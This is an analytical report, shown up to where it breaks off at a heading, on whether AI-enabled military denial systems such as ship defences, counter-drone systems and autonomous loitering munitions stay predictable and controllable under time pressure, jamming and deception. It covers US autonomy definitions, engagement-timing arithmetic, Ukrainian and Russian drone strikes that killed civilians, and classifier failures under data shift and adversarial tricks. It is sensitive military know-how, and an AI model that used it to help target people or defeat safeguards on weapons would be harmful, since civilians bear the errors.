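# Whether AI-Enabled Military Denial Capabilities Can Stay Predictable and Controllable Under Operational Pressure

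## What denial capabilities are and where AI enters them

A denial capability is a weapon or system that makes an attack fail, or makes an area too dangerous to enter. The usual examples are missile defences, sea mines, counter-drone guns and large groups of cheap attack drones. A retaliatory force, by contrast, hurts an attacker after the attack. Software has run parts of denial systems for decades. More recently, engineers have begun to train some of that software on data instead of writing its rules, and nobody can tell how a trained program will behave by reading its code. Commanders therefore find it harder to foresee what such a system will do and to stop it when it goes wrong, most of all during a sudden attack by an enemy who is trying to confuse the system.

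### Denial and punishment

Around 1960, the American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by denial from deterrence by punishment, his term for the nuclear retaliation that most writing on deterrence then dealt with. He argued that a defender could also deter through "the capability to deny the other party any gains from the move" (Snyder 1960, quoted in Rushby 2025, *An introduction to deterrence by denial*). Brookings' *Taiwan and the dangerous illogic of deterrence by denial* describes the US choice as convincing China either that it would lose a fight over the island or that the harm from winning would outweigh the benefits.

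A small formula shows why the two threats put different demands on the forces behind them. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, takes it from another political scientist, Alexander George. Let B be the benefit an attacker hopes for, C the cost of attacking, R the damage the attacker expects to suffer, and p the probability that the defender responds. Deterrence is likely to succeed when

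p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

which rearranges to p > B / (B + C + R). Suppose cost and damage together come to nine times the benefit, as they easily might after a nuclear strike. The threat then works if the attacker puts the chance of a response at better than one in ten. If they come to only a quarter of the benefit, the chance has to be better than four in five. Snyder's own assessment, in a 1959 monograph that Yamashita summarises, was that a denying response is likely but does comparatively little damage, while a punishing one is less likely and does a great deal. So a denial threat depends heavily on p. (Snyder also granted that no perfectly sharp line separates the two. A minefield that stops a fleet costs it ships as well.)

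For a denial force, p has to cover both the defender's will to shoot and the chance that the defence works, because deterrence depends on the attacker's "estimate of the probability of gaining his objective", a phrase quoted by Gallagher (2019) in *State of Deterrence by Denial*. Wirtz (2018), in *How Does Nuclear Deterrence Differ from Conventional Deterrence?*, calls conventional threats "contestable" because battles are hard to predict, so the target of the threat can doubt that the defender would succeed. Automation probably appeals in good part because it could reduce that doubt. A defence that reacts in a second and runs around the clock raises p, provided that it also does what its owners expect.

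Zilincik and Sweijs (2023) point out in *Beyond deterrence* that denial forces must also do the actual defending if deterrence fails, so their behaviour under fire matters in practice. In *Legacies Worth Considering*, Zilincik (2026) traces the term "denial" to two traditions. Snyder's concerns the enemy's objectives and favours displaying the defence openly, since the aim is to change the enemy's mind. An older naval tradition concerns the enemy's freedom to move through an area and allows for surprise. Most of the weapons below can serve either purpose, but an enemy can study a displayed defence and build decoys for it.

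### The main families

Point defences protect a single ship or base against incoming attacks. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-directed gun, has been at sea since 1980, and in its automatic mode it searches for, tracks and fires at targets without human approval. Area air defences use longer-range missiles to protect a city or a fleet. The best known is Patriot, an American land-based system from the 1980s. Because it can shoot at aircraft as well as missiles, a mistaken shot may kill an aircrew.

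Mines are the oldest and simplest kind of denial capability. A contact mine fires when a hull strikes it. Influence mines, which navies were already laying in the Second World War, fire when a ship's magnetism or noise crosses a set level. Anti-radar loitering munitions work similarly from the air, circling over an area until a radar switches on and then diving at it. Israel's Harpy has done this since the early 1990s, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes it as arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's present definition.

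The two newest families come from the spread of cheap drones. Counter-drone systems join radars, cameras and radio receivers to jammers, guns or small interceptors. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the Pentagon is trying to buy them faster. With massed drones, the defender keeps large numbers of cheap, expendable aircraft or boats waiting for a landing force or an armoured column. Rushby summarises a similar proposal by Maximilian Bremer and Kelly Grieco for the US Air Force to deny China control of the air with many small, cheap, dispersed weapons.

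Automatic defensive fire is more than forty years old and does not need AI in the current sense. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that when the Pentagon revised its policy in 2023, an official said not all autonomous weapons would include AI. Learned components are newer. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025, as autonomous, and Just Security notes reports that it uses AI to perceive, select and engage targets without an operator. The Harpy also finds its targets without an operator, but it looks for the signal of a working radar, which an engineer can describe in advance and which no bus or ambulance emits. A weapon that searches by camera has to tell a military vehicle from a civilian one by its appearance, in any light and from any angle.

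### One engagement, step by step

These systems use three kinds of software. Fixed rules are instructions that an engineer wrote and can read back, such as "treat anything faster than this, inside this circle, as a threat". A learned classifier is a program trained on many labelled examples to assign things to categories, using a large set of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. A language model is trained on text and produces text, including plans, summaries and commands to other software.

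The engagement sequence is the series of steps from first detection to checking the result. The table shows this sequence for a single drone approaching an air base. The entries in the right-hand column vary a good deal between real systems.

| Step | At the air base | What usually does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A radar echo rises above the background and a camera turns towards it | Fixed thresholds for the radar; often a learned detector for the camera |
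| Track | Software joins successive echoes into a path and predicts the next position | Fixed mathematics |
| Identify | The system looks for a friendly transponder reply, checks speed and height, then examines the image and any radio signal | Fixed rules for the reply, speed and height; learned classifiers for the image and the signal |
| Decide | Software ranks the threats and picks a weapon; a person approves, watches or has no part | Fixed rules on zones and priorities; learned ranking in some newer systems; language models in the planning beforehand |
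| Fire | The gun aims ahead of the drone, or an interceptor homes in on it | Fixed calculation; learned image recognition in some homing weapons |
| Assess | Sensors check whether the drone is still flying | Fixed rules or learned image comparison; a language model may write up the result |

Learned classifiers matter most at the identification step. This is risky because a mistake there carries through every later step, and the gun will aim accurately at the wrong target.

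Language models are used further from the moment of firing, in work where the time available runs to minutes or hours. Just Security describes "agentic warfare", an idea from the company Scale AI in which AI systems would "plan, test, and execute, multi-step actions" and propose courses of action to commanders. The same article cites the war in Iran as evidence that AI already automates or advises on work that comes before and after the shot. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole chain of software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and times the strike as a weapon system in its own right. That seems right at least for software whose output crews seldom overrule. If a planning program in effect picks the target and a missile merely flies to it, a review of the missile alone will not cover how the target was chosen.

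### Three categories of autonomy

Countries have no agreed international definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The American definitions are the ones in widest use, and they come from Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). (The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days; the wording here is that of January 2023.)

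Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon that does not need a person's approval to attack, but a person can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The directive does not cover mines. It does cover operator-supervised defences of bases and crewed vessels against sudden or saturating attacks, but exempts them from its senior review if their targets are objects and not people.

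Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon needs an operator only to select its targets. The weapon itself may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank those the operator selects, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target. These functions cover most of the table above.

A machine's category also depends on how a military uses it. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", which would make them operator-supervised. But its chief executive said in a 2023 interview, cited by Just Security, that the operator must approve or abort each attack, which would make them semi-autonomous. Changing the procedure, or perhaps a software setting, could move the same drone from one category to the other.

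Just Security gives an example in which aerial reconnaissance spots a formation of enemy tanks and a brigade launches a group of drones against it. The formation is a specific target group under the directive, and a human chose it, so the attack is semi-autonomous. When the drones arrive twenty minutes later, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The question is whether the drones may now search for them one by one.

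Under the directive, a particular formation of tanks counts as a specific target group, but a particular *model* of tank does not. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour can be 10 kilometres away after twenty minutes, so the drones would be searching a circle of more than 300 square kilometres for anything that looks like the right sort of vehicle. Some of the vehicles they find may never have belonged to the formation. The enemy's movement has therefore led the drones to choose targets by type, as an autonomous weapon does, with no change to their software.

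The directive partly addresses this by requiring a weapon to break off or ask the operator for further input if it cannot finish an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. The drones should therefore break off if the commander set tight limits, but if the limits were as loose as "this valley, for an hour", a search may stay within them and still not be what anyone intended. Asking the operator also requires a radio link, which the enemy has strong reason to jam.

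### Predictable and controllable

We can infer little from a weapon's category about whether it will behave as intended. The White House memorandum defines separate terms for that. Reliability is the "ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Robustness is the ability to "maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", including those "outside intended operating conditions". Controllability is the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to "take corrective action as needed".

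The definition of reliability covers performance only "under given conditions." A counter-drone system that performs flawlessly on a clear desert range is reliable there, but that result is weak evidence of how it will perform on a wet night over a harbour. Robustness covers the harbour case, but its definition does not specify what level of performance is enough. The definition of controllability does not mention time, and it should, because a correction that arrives after the missile has hit is useless. The directive's phrase about stopping "before unacceptable levels of damage occur" adds that time limit.

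The memorandum does not define predictability. A useful definition is how well the people who field a system can say in advance what it will do in the conditions it will meet. Predictability in this sense depends on the people as well as the machine, since a weapon's designers may be able to predict its behavior even when the crew that inherits it cannot.

A system can be predictable or controllable without being both. A moored contact mine is predictable because it explodes when a hull strikes it hard enough. It is not controllable, because once the minelayer has left, no one can watch it, deactivate it or signal to it that the approaching ship is a ferry.

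In the reverse case, a system is controllable but unpredictable. The air base might have a camera system whose learned classifier occasionally mistakes a gull or a kite for an attack drone, for reasons its makers cannot reconstruct. The system holds fire until an operator approves, and the operator has two minutes and a clear picture, which is enough to catch the mistakes. If the operator had only five seconds, the same equipment would be neither predictable nor, in practice, controllable. Controllability therefore depends on the machine, the crew and the situation together, and an enemy can influence the situation.

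### Operational pressure and the question it raises

Operational pressure means the wartime conditions of little time, many simultaneous targets, lost communications, deception, fatigue and unfamiliar surroundings. Most of these appear in the directive in some form. Its exemption for local defence concerns "time-critical or saturation attacks", and its entry on causes of failure includes degraded communications, jamming, decoys, human error, spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals) and unanticipated situations on the battlefield.

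A competent attacker combines these strains. A raid meant to swamp a defence will probably include decoys and jamming, and come when the crew is tired. Tests that apply one strain at a time therefore tend to understate the problem, because one strain may remove what is needed to cope with another. An operator needs time to spot a decoy, which a large raid may not allow, and a drone that should ask for instructions needs a radio link, which jamming may cut.

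Whether AI-enabled denial systems can stay predictable and controllable under such pressure depends on the system and, about as much, on its surroundings. A gun that fires only at fast objects closing on its own ship is easier to keep predictable and controllable than a camera-guided drone that searches for vehicles to attack along a road. But rules that work for the gun in open ocean may not work near an airport. Any answer also has to include how much error remains, because every system will have some.

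The Department of Defense aims to reduce unintended engagements, meaning force against people or things that the commander did not intend to attack, to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It adds that this does not mean getting the lowest possible risk by never firing. Its directive sets no number, and a single figure is unlikely to suit every weapon. A ship's crew that waits until it is nearly certain before each shot will mistakenly shoot down fewer airliners but also let more missiles through.

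Even with a small error rate, the chance of a mistake also grows with use. If a classifier wrongly marks one harmless object in every thousand as hostile, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake in a thousand harmless objects is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. In practice the errors may well not be independent, because a hundred batteries running the same trained model share its weaknesses. A condition that causes an error in one may cause the same error in all hundred on the same night. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, and an average error rate does not show how likely it is.

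## How short reaction times and lost communications shift decisions to machines

Commanders hand firing decisions to machines mainly because some attackers reach their target within seconds of coming into view, and because an enemy can jam the radio link a person would need to approve a shot. The clearest case of the time problem is a ship under attack from low-flying missiles, because most of the numbers can be calculated from geometry.

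### The time budget of a ship's defence

Radar waves travel almost straight while the sea curves away beneath them, so a missile that flies low enough stays hidden until it is close. (The air bends the waves down a little, and engineers allow for this by treating the Earth's radius as a third larger than it is.) The range at which a radar can first see a target is roughly

d = 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is in kilometres and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antenna and the target in metres. An antenna 20 metres above the water sees a missile flying at 5 metres from 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 kilometres. A missile travelling at 290 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 95 seconds. One travelling at 900 metres a second takes 31.

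The defence itself uses much of that time. Suppose the radar needs 10 seconds to confirm the echo and build a track, and the ship's interceptors average 800 metres a second. The last useful interception happens 2 kilometres out, since wreckage from a closer one may still hit the ship. The crew wants time for a second shot in case the first misses, and needs 5 seconds to see whether it has. These are round, illustrative numbers and don't describe any particular navy.

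The latest time to launch the first interceptor can be calculated by working backwards from the second. To meet the slower missile at 2 kilometres, the second interceptor must launch when the missile is 2.7 kilometres away. If assessing the first shot takes 5 seconds, the first interceptor must meet the missile at 4.2 kilometres. It must therefore launch when the missile is 5.7 kilometres away, about 20 seconds before impact. For the faster missile, the same calculation shows that the first interceptor must launch when the missile is 18.6 kilometres away.

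| | Missile at 290 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon to impact | 95 s | 31 s |
| Detection and tracking | 10 s | 10 s |
| Latest first launch, if the crew wants a second shot | 20 s before impact | 21 s before impact |
| Time left for a person | about 65 s | none |
| Time left for a person, with one shot only | about 76 s | 16 s |

A minute gives an officer time to study the track and ask a colleague about it. Against the faster missile, the officer gets 16 seconds, and only by giving up the second shot. If each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of hitting, and misses are independent, two shots stop the missile 91 per cent of the time and one shot 70 per cent. Waiting for approval therefore lowers the chance of stopping the missile by 21 percentage points. The crew could launch both interceptors together and keep the 91 per cent chance, but it would then use two on every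 target, including those the first would have hit. Better equipment would change the time available by only seconds. If tracking took 5 seconds instead of 10, the officer would have 5 seconds to decide and the crew could still take both shots.

### When many missiles arrive together

A ship can guide only a limited number of interceptors at once, because each fire channel (the equipment that steers an interceptor towards one target) is occupied until its engagement ends. If a group of the slower missiles crosses the horizon together and the software fires as soon as it has tracks, a ship with four channels has time for twenty shots, five in succession from each channel.

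If an officer must approve each shot and takes 10 seconds to do so, only seven shots can be approved in the 76 seconds between the end of tracking and the last useful launch. Against ten missiles, the automatic defence can fire twice at each, and on average about one gets through. With officer approval, the defence cannot fire at three of the missiles, and on average five get through.

In general, if W is the time available for launching and a is the time each approval takes, shot-by-shot approval starts to let attackers through when the raid is larger than W/a. To use all twenty shots, this officer would have to approve one roughly every four seconds for more than a minute. An attacker who can count fire channels can also estimate how fast people make decisions, and will probably size the raid accordingly.

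The officer could instead give a single approval to fire on everything low and closing from the north-west for the next two minutes. If that decision takes 10 seconds, each channel loses one of its five shots, leaving the ship sixteen in total. That seems a reasonable loss in exchange for a human check. Against the faster missiles, the check takes up a much larger share of the shots, because each channel has time for only two. A 5-second pause cuts that to one, so the ship fires four interceptors instead of eight.

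Saturation attacks on Ukraine have mostly worked by wearing down its air defences over time. CSIS (2025) found in Ukrainian air force data that launches of Shaheds, which are one-way attack drones, rose sharply from September 2024. Fewer than one in ten hits its target, according to CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, but each costs only around $35,000, so Russia can launch them in bulk almost daily. Russia has since added jet-powered drones, which Meduza's *Russia is wearing down Kyiv's air defenses with near-daily drone attacks* (2026) describes as faster, harder to shoot down and arriving in waves by day as well as night. Zoria's *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (2026) puts Ukraine's success rate against them in September at 55%.

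Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, cites an analyst's count of 60 to 65 jet drones sent against Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours. Two December days there have about sixteen hours of daylight in total, so the average was about one drone every 15 minutes. At that rate a crew has time to approve each shot, though drones that arrive in groups can still overwhelm a battery. The attack mainly strains the crew's stamina and its stock of interceptors. Automation may well help a crew that has not slept, but that is a separate argument from the one about short reaction times.

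### What a drone does when its link fails

The second reason to delegate decisions to a drone is that its radio link to the operator can fail or lag. A jammer broadcasts strong noise on the drone's frequencies until the operator's commands no longer get through. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, describes Russia using portable jammers to protect a valuable vehicle or gun out to 200 or 300 metres, and large ones to disrupt whole areas. Ukraine's own jammers also cut off Ukrainian drones, according to the commander of its drone forces, and hills block the signal too. Even a working link can lag by two or three seconds, in which time a lorry at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres.

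What happens after the link fails depends on instructions that somebody loaded before launch.

| After the link fails, the drone | A person has already chosen | The software chooses |
|---|---|---|
| holds its course until the signal returns, or gives up | to wait | nothing about the target |
| finishes its attack on a locked target | the individual target | the final path |
| flies to stored coordinates | the place | the route |
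| searches a set area for a type of object | the area and the type | the individual target |
| searches until its fuel runs out | at most the type | the target and the place |

Some systems combine several of these. VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting kit, has a cruise mode that holds height, speed and direction through a jammed zone so that the pilot can take over again on the far side. It also has terminal guidance, which steers the drone over the last stretch to a target the pilot has picked. A module from another Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, provides terminal guidance for $50 to $100. The pilot flips a switch to lock onto a target, such as a lorry, and one algorithm then follows it while another flies the drone. Just Security notes that early versions of the American Switchblade 600 could also pursue a chosen target after losing their data link.

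Terminal guidance defeats the small jammers because the drone can lock on before it enters their 300-metre range. CSIS puts the average range of automatic target recognition in combat at about a kilometre, up from 300 metres. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last kilometre in 36 seconds, so the pilot's decision is at most 36 seconds old when the drone hits. People can climb out of a vehicle or surrender in that time, but the vehicle is still the one the pilot chose, and under the American definitions the weapon remains semi-autonomous.

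A drone that searches for targets has no such limit on how old the decision can be. An early, disputed case occurred in Libya, where the Turkish Kargu-2 drone reportedly attacked convoys and retreating fighters without a data link. Some analysts concluded from a 2021 United Nations report that the drone had acted autonomously, but its manufacturer rejects that reading.

### The record in Ukraine, 2025 and 2026

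The most quoted hit rates come from CSIS, whose interviews suggest that onboard navigation raises success from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Its sources count a strike within a "reasonable radius" as a success, so these rates don't measure how often a drone hits the weak point of a tank. The starting figure is also uncertain. Front-line operators told the same researchers that ordinary missions with small first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies through a camera feed, succeed 10–15 per cent of the time, and that highly skilled pilots succeed 30–50 per cent of the time.

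A former drone operator writing in War on the Rocks counted hits on 43 per cent of his unit's sorties. The rate fell to between 20 and 30 per cent when he included missions the unit declined because of weather, faults or jamming. Terminal guidance multiplies success by less than two or by as much as seven, depending on which baseline is right. The true figure for an average crew is probably somewhere in the middle, and even the low end would be a strong reason to buy terminal guidance.

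The guidance works at least some of the time. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a video feed, intercepted by Russia, in which a Ukrainian drone locks on and continues its attack after losing the signal. The guidance can also hit things that no pilot would choose to target. Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* cites footage from January 2024 of a Russian Lancet-3 that locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

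There is less evidence that drones choose their own targets. The main case from 2025 is Russia's V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence calls autonomous. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who has examined recovered V2Us, estimated that Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 a day by mid-May, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). The drone appears to navigate by comparing its camera's view with stored pictures of the ground. It has only one satellite-navigation module, which Ukrainian military intelligence, quoted in *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI*, said probably meant that jamming had led Russia to give up on satellite navigation.

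Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us attacked the village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025 after apparently detecting vehicles near a parcel office and people at a market. Long War Journal suggests that the software could not distinguish civilian targets from military ones, or that its makers had programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because soldiers drive them too. Alternatively, a person may have picked the targets, since the V2U carries a mobile-data modem with a Ukrainian SIM card through which a pilot can fly it. The article gives no hit rate for the V2U, and an outsider would struggle to calculate one without knowing what each drone was searching for.

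Analysts at the time disagreed with the Ukrainian description, or at least used stricter definitions. CSIS said in March 2025 that true autonomy had not reached the battlefield, and the Institute for the Study of War (2025) reported that drones with machine learning still needed an operator to identify a target.

A strike in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is better documented. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, describes about six Russian Molniya drones, one of which exploded at a petrol station and killed three civilians. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none was transmitting. They carried Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars. Investigators believe that an operator set the petrol station as the destination and left the software to pick the final target there, such as a propane tank.

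The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that the drone failed to fly around a nearby building and blew up before it reached its target. On that account, a person had already chosen to attack a petrol station, and the software's mistake was in navigation. The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was steering the drone remotely. The claim that the software was selecting targets depends more on Ukrainian experts' reading of the code, and the wreckage reporters photographed came from other drones in the campaign.

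Ukraine is testing its own target-selecting systems in Crimea, according to its former defence minister. Meduza reports that until the summer of 2026, both sides had limited their large-scale use of machine vision to locking on to targets that an operator had chosen.

By December the same worry had arisen in Kyiv. Skuratov (2026), in *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*, relays a Financial Times report that Russia increasingly attacks the capital with drones that use AI to detect targets, to get around Ukrainian jamming. Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that a jammed drone of this type normally keeps looking for a target until it runs out of fuel, but that it can also be programmed to strike anywhere. Jamming may make an ordinary remote-controlled drone harmless, but if Beskrestnov is right, one of these drones jammed over a city can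 still hit apartment blocks.

### What the pressures force, and what they leave open

Given the ship's figures, a crew that wants to fire both its shots at a missile travelling at 900 metres a second has to let the machine make the final firing decision. But people can decide hours earlier, using a chart of the civilian air routes, where to switch on the ship's automatic mode, how long to leave it on, and what the machine may shoot at.

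The missiles that leave no time for a human decision are also the easiest to describe in a rule. An airliner cruises at about 250 metres a second and an altitude of ten kilometres, so a rule that permits fire only at objects flying below 50 metres and closing at more than 600 metres a second excludes every airliner and nearly every friendly aircraft. Speed alone is much less useful for telling a slower missile from an airliner, but an officer facing a single slow missile has a minute to look. At sea, therefore, the need for automatic fire and the danger of it do not always rise together, though they can on land, where army and civilian vehicles share the roads.

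Watson argues in *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality* that shrinking warning times make restraint look irrational to leaders, and that armed forces must therefore govern their own speed. One way to do that is to decide in advance where, when and at what class of target a weapon may fire, which takes no time during the attack. But someone must foresee the situation and change these limits when, for example, a ship moves into busier waters.

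Jamming shifts fewer decisions to machines than is often supposed. It stops the operator from intervening, but the people who programmed the drone have already decided whether it will abort, finish the attack or search for a target when it loses the signal. For a bridge or a fuel depot, stored coordinates are enough. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian investigation of Russian long-range weapons, identifies moving targets far behind the front as the case where autonomy is harder to avoid, because an attacker can hit them only with a robust communications network or a weapon that searches for targets itself. Restraint also weakens a defence against moving targets, since an invading column can gain considerable protection from a jammer if the defender's drones always abort when they lose the signal.

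The same investigation argues that cheap mass production cancels out even a 25 per cent error rate. This is nearly true for the attacker, because if each drone independently picks the right object three times in four, at least one of four drones sent after a target will choose correctly 99.6 per cent of the time. But a hundred drones will also make about 25 wrong choices, and each of those may be a house. Sending more drones makes up for missed targets but increases the number of mistaken ones, so accepting that error rate means deciding how much the losses of people hit by mistake matter.

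### Whether the shortage of time is itself a choice

A sceptic can object that much of this urgency results from earlier decisions. The 31-second figure applies to a radar on a 20-metre mast. A radar in an aircraft at 3,000 metres detects the same missile from about 235 kilometres, when it is more than four minutes away. More fire channels would help with large raids, and so would keeping the ship further from the enemy's coast.

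Militaries can also choose how to keep operators connected to their drones. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russia and Ukraine turned to mass use of fibre-optic drones, which take commands through a cable that can't be jammed, after struggling with machine learning at the front in 2024 and early 2025. Russia has also fitted long-range drones with cameras and linked them in a mesh network, in which each drone relays signals for the others, according to *Very difficult to defeat* (Moroziuk, 2026). *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) describes drones that pilots still fly by hand until the last stretch, and adds that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable for military purposes.

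Part of autonomy's appeal is that it saves soldiers and training time, which has little to do with jamming. CSIS found that Ukraine wants it mainly to spare a limited supply of soldiers, and that a recruit can learn to use a self-guiding drone in anything from half an hour to a day. These are serious reasons for an outnumbered army, but another army might weigh them differently.

The counterargument is that every alternative has limits, which the enemy tries to exploit. A radar aircraft cannot stay up forever and is itself a target. Interceptors fired beyond the ship's horizon need guidance from a sensor that can detect the target. A cable-controlled drone can fly only as far as its cable reaches, and a mesh network fails if the defender shoots down enough relay drones. Attackers also replace slower weapons with faster ones, as the jet drones over Kyiv show.

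The objection seems to hold for planning but not for the moment of attack. A navy that decides against radar aircraft has in effect decided, perhaps ten years ahead, to depend more on automatic fire, and it should judge the purchase with that in mind. A captain who sees four fast missiles cross the horizon can no longer change that decision, and taking five seconds to approve the defence would leave the ship time to fire only four interceptors instead of eight.

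## Why target recognition fails outside test conditions and what testing can prove

A commander who decides in advance where a weapon may fire, and at what, still depends on software to recognise the target. Learned classifiers do this well on images that resemble their training data and often much worse on others. Trials can measure performance on familiar images quite precisely, but performance in war is harder to establish because the enemy can influence what the sensors record.

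### From sensor data to a confidence score

A camera delivers an image as a grid of numbers, one or more for each point. A learned classifier multiplies and adds those numbers through many layers, using weights that its makers set by training, and finishes with one raw score for each category on its list. In a common design, a last step turns the raw scores (z) into confidence scores that add up to one:

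confidence in category i = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ)]

Suppose the list is tank, lorry and bus, and an image produces raw scores of 5, 2 and 1. The exponentials of these scores are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 158.5, so the confidence in "tank" is 148.4 divided by 158.5, or about 94 per cent.

If the same classifier is shown a combine harvester, which was not in its training data, its three confidence scores must still add up to one, so it has to label the harvester a tank, a lorry or a bus. If the harvester's bulk and long unloading pipe produce raw scores of 10 for tank, 4 for lorry and 2 for bus, the confidence in "tank" rises to 99.7 per cent. The formula compares the categories with one another and has no term for how unfamiliar the object is. Designers can help by adding an "other" category or letting every score be low at once, but the software still learns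 what "other" looks like from examples that somebody thought to collect.

A model can also learn any pattern that separates the labelled examples in training, even one unrelated to the object. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, trained drone detectors on public thermal videos, some of which had text on the screen. One detector mistook stray characters of that text for drones.

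Confidence scores can be perfectly accurate on familiar data. Engineers check this by counting whether objects scored at 90 per cent match their labels nine times in ten, but the result holds only for similar data. In the field there are no correct labels to check against, so accuracy has to be estimated without them. One way is to average the system's own confidence scores, but *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) shows that estimates of this type tend to be too high once conditions change. The paper's alternative, which compares the detector's outputs with the mix of labels in the training set, gives more reliable estimates. It presumably works best while the mix in the field stays close to the training mix, and a war would change that mix.

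Older software built on fixed rules also misidentifies objects. American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, for example, but engineers could trace those errors to particular rules afterwards.

### How the data shifts

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build and test a system and the data it receives in use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) sorts such shifts by what changes. The inputs may look different, as they would for a car designed for American roads but driven in Britain. The mix of categories may change while each category looks the same, which greatly affects false alarms. The right answer may also change while the picture stays the same, as when a white pickup that belonged to a farmer in March belongs to an enemy gun crew in April.

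Weather is the most ordinary cause of failure. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) notes that developers build and test most camera-based drone detectors in clear air, and that a leading set of test videos contains no bad weather. Damage also changes how targets look. A recognition system may still identify a burnt-out tank as a tank, attracting a second missile, and fail to recognize a working tank that has lost its side panels. New equipment arrives throughout a war, and crews alter existing equipment by welding cages over it or covering it in branches.

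Unlike bad weather, decoys and other forms of deception are designed to cause errors. A classifier labels a good inflatable tank as a "tank" because it has learned what tanks look like. Other tricks exploit patterns that people ignore. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, cites a demonstration in which strips of tape on a stop sign caused an image classifier to label it as a speed limit sign, and warns that an enemy might also tamper with the training data.

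The same group describes a failure that involved no enemy deception. Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis programme, was initially trained mainly on images from the war in Afghanistan. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, analysts tried to use Maven to track refugees, but it was of little use until satellite images of Ukraine were collected and added to the training set.

### How large the drops are

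Two 2026 papers from TNO, a Dutch research institute, put numbers on the effect. Both use mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises as a detector finds more of the objects, raises fewer false alarms and draws its boxes more exactly. (It is not the percentage of vehicles found.)

Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, trained a detector to find vehicles in infrared images taken from drones, mostly flying at 40 to 120 metres. It scored 63.3 on new images from the same collections, 50.8 on a different collection with a similar viewpoint, and only 25.6 on images from drones flying at 5 to 20 metres. A person who can spot a car from 100 metres up can also spot one from 10, so a human tester might not think to look for this kind of failure.

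*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector trained to recognise 15 types of military vehicle from 360 photographs of uncamouflaged ones. Its score fell from 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles to 56.8 on vehicles under foliage, netting or patterned covers. The camouflaged test set had only 303 images, and most were close-ups in which the vehicle was plainly visible. The detector mainly struggled to tell one type from another. For a weapon that may attack any armoured vehicle, confusing types is a milder error than missing the vehicle or firing at a tractor, but it matters a lot where both armies drive similar tanks.

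The training sets in these experiments are small partly because military images are hard to get. Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026), in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, point out that many such images show rare events or restricted equipment, and that public sources offer little variety. An armed force with its own archive would probably do better than these figures, but it would still lack images of equipment the enemy has not yet shown.

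Changing the camera can be enough to make a detector less accurate. Lenhard and colleagues used recordings of the same drone flights from two thermal cameras. On the second camera's images, a detector trained on the first camera's images scored 46, while one trained on the second camera's own images scored 69. In the opposite direction, the loss was about one point. These scores use a looser standard for the bounding boxes, so they are not directly comparable with the Dutch scores. Nobody could have predicted the asymmetry from the cameras' specifications, and a buyer who tested the swap in only one direction could have misjudged the loss in the other.

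### Why most alarms can be false

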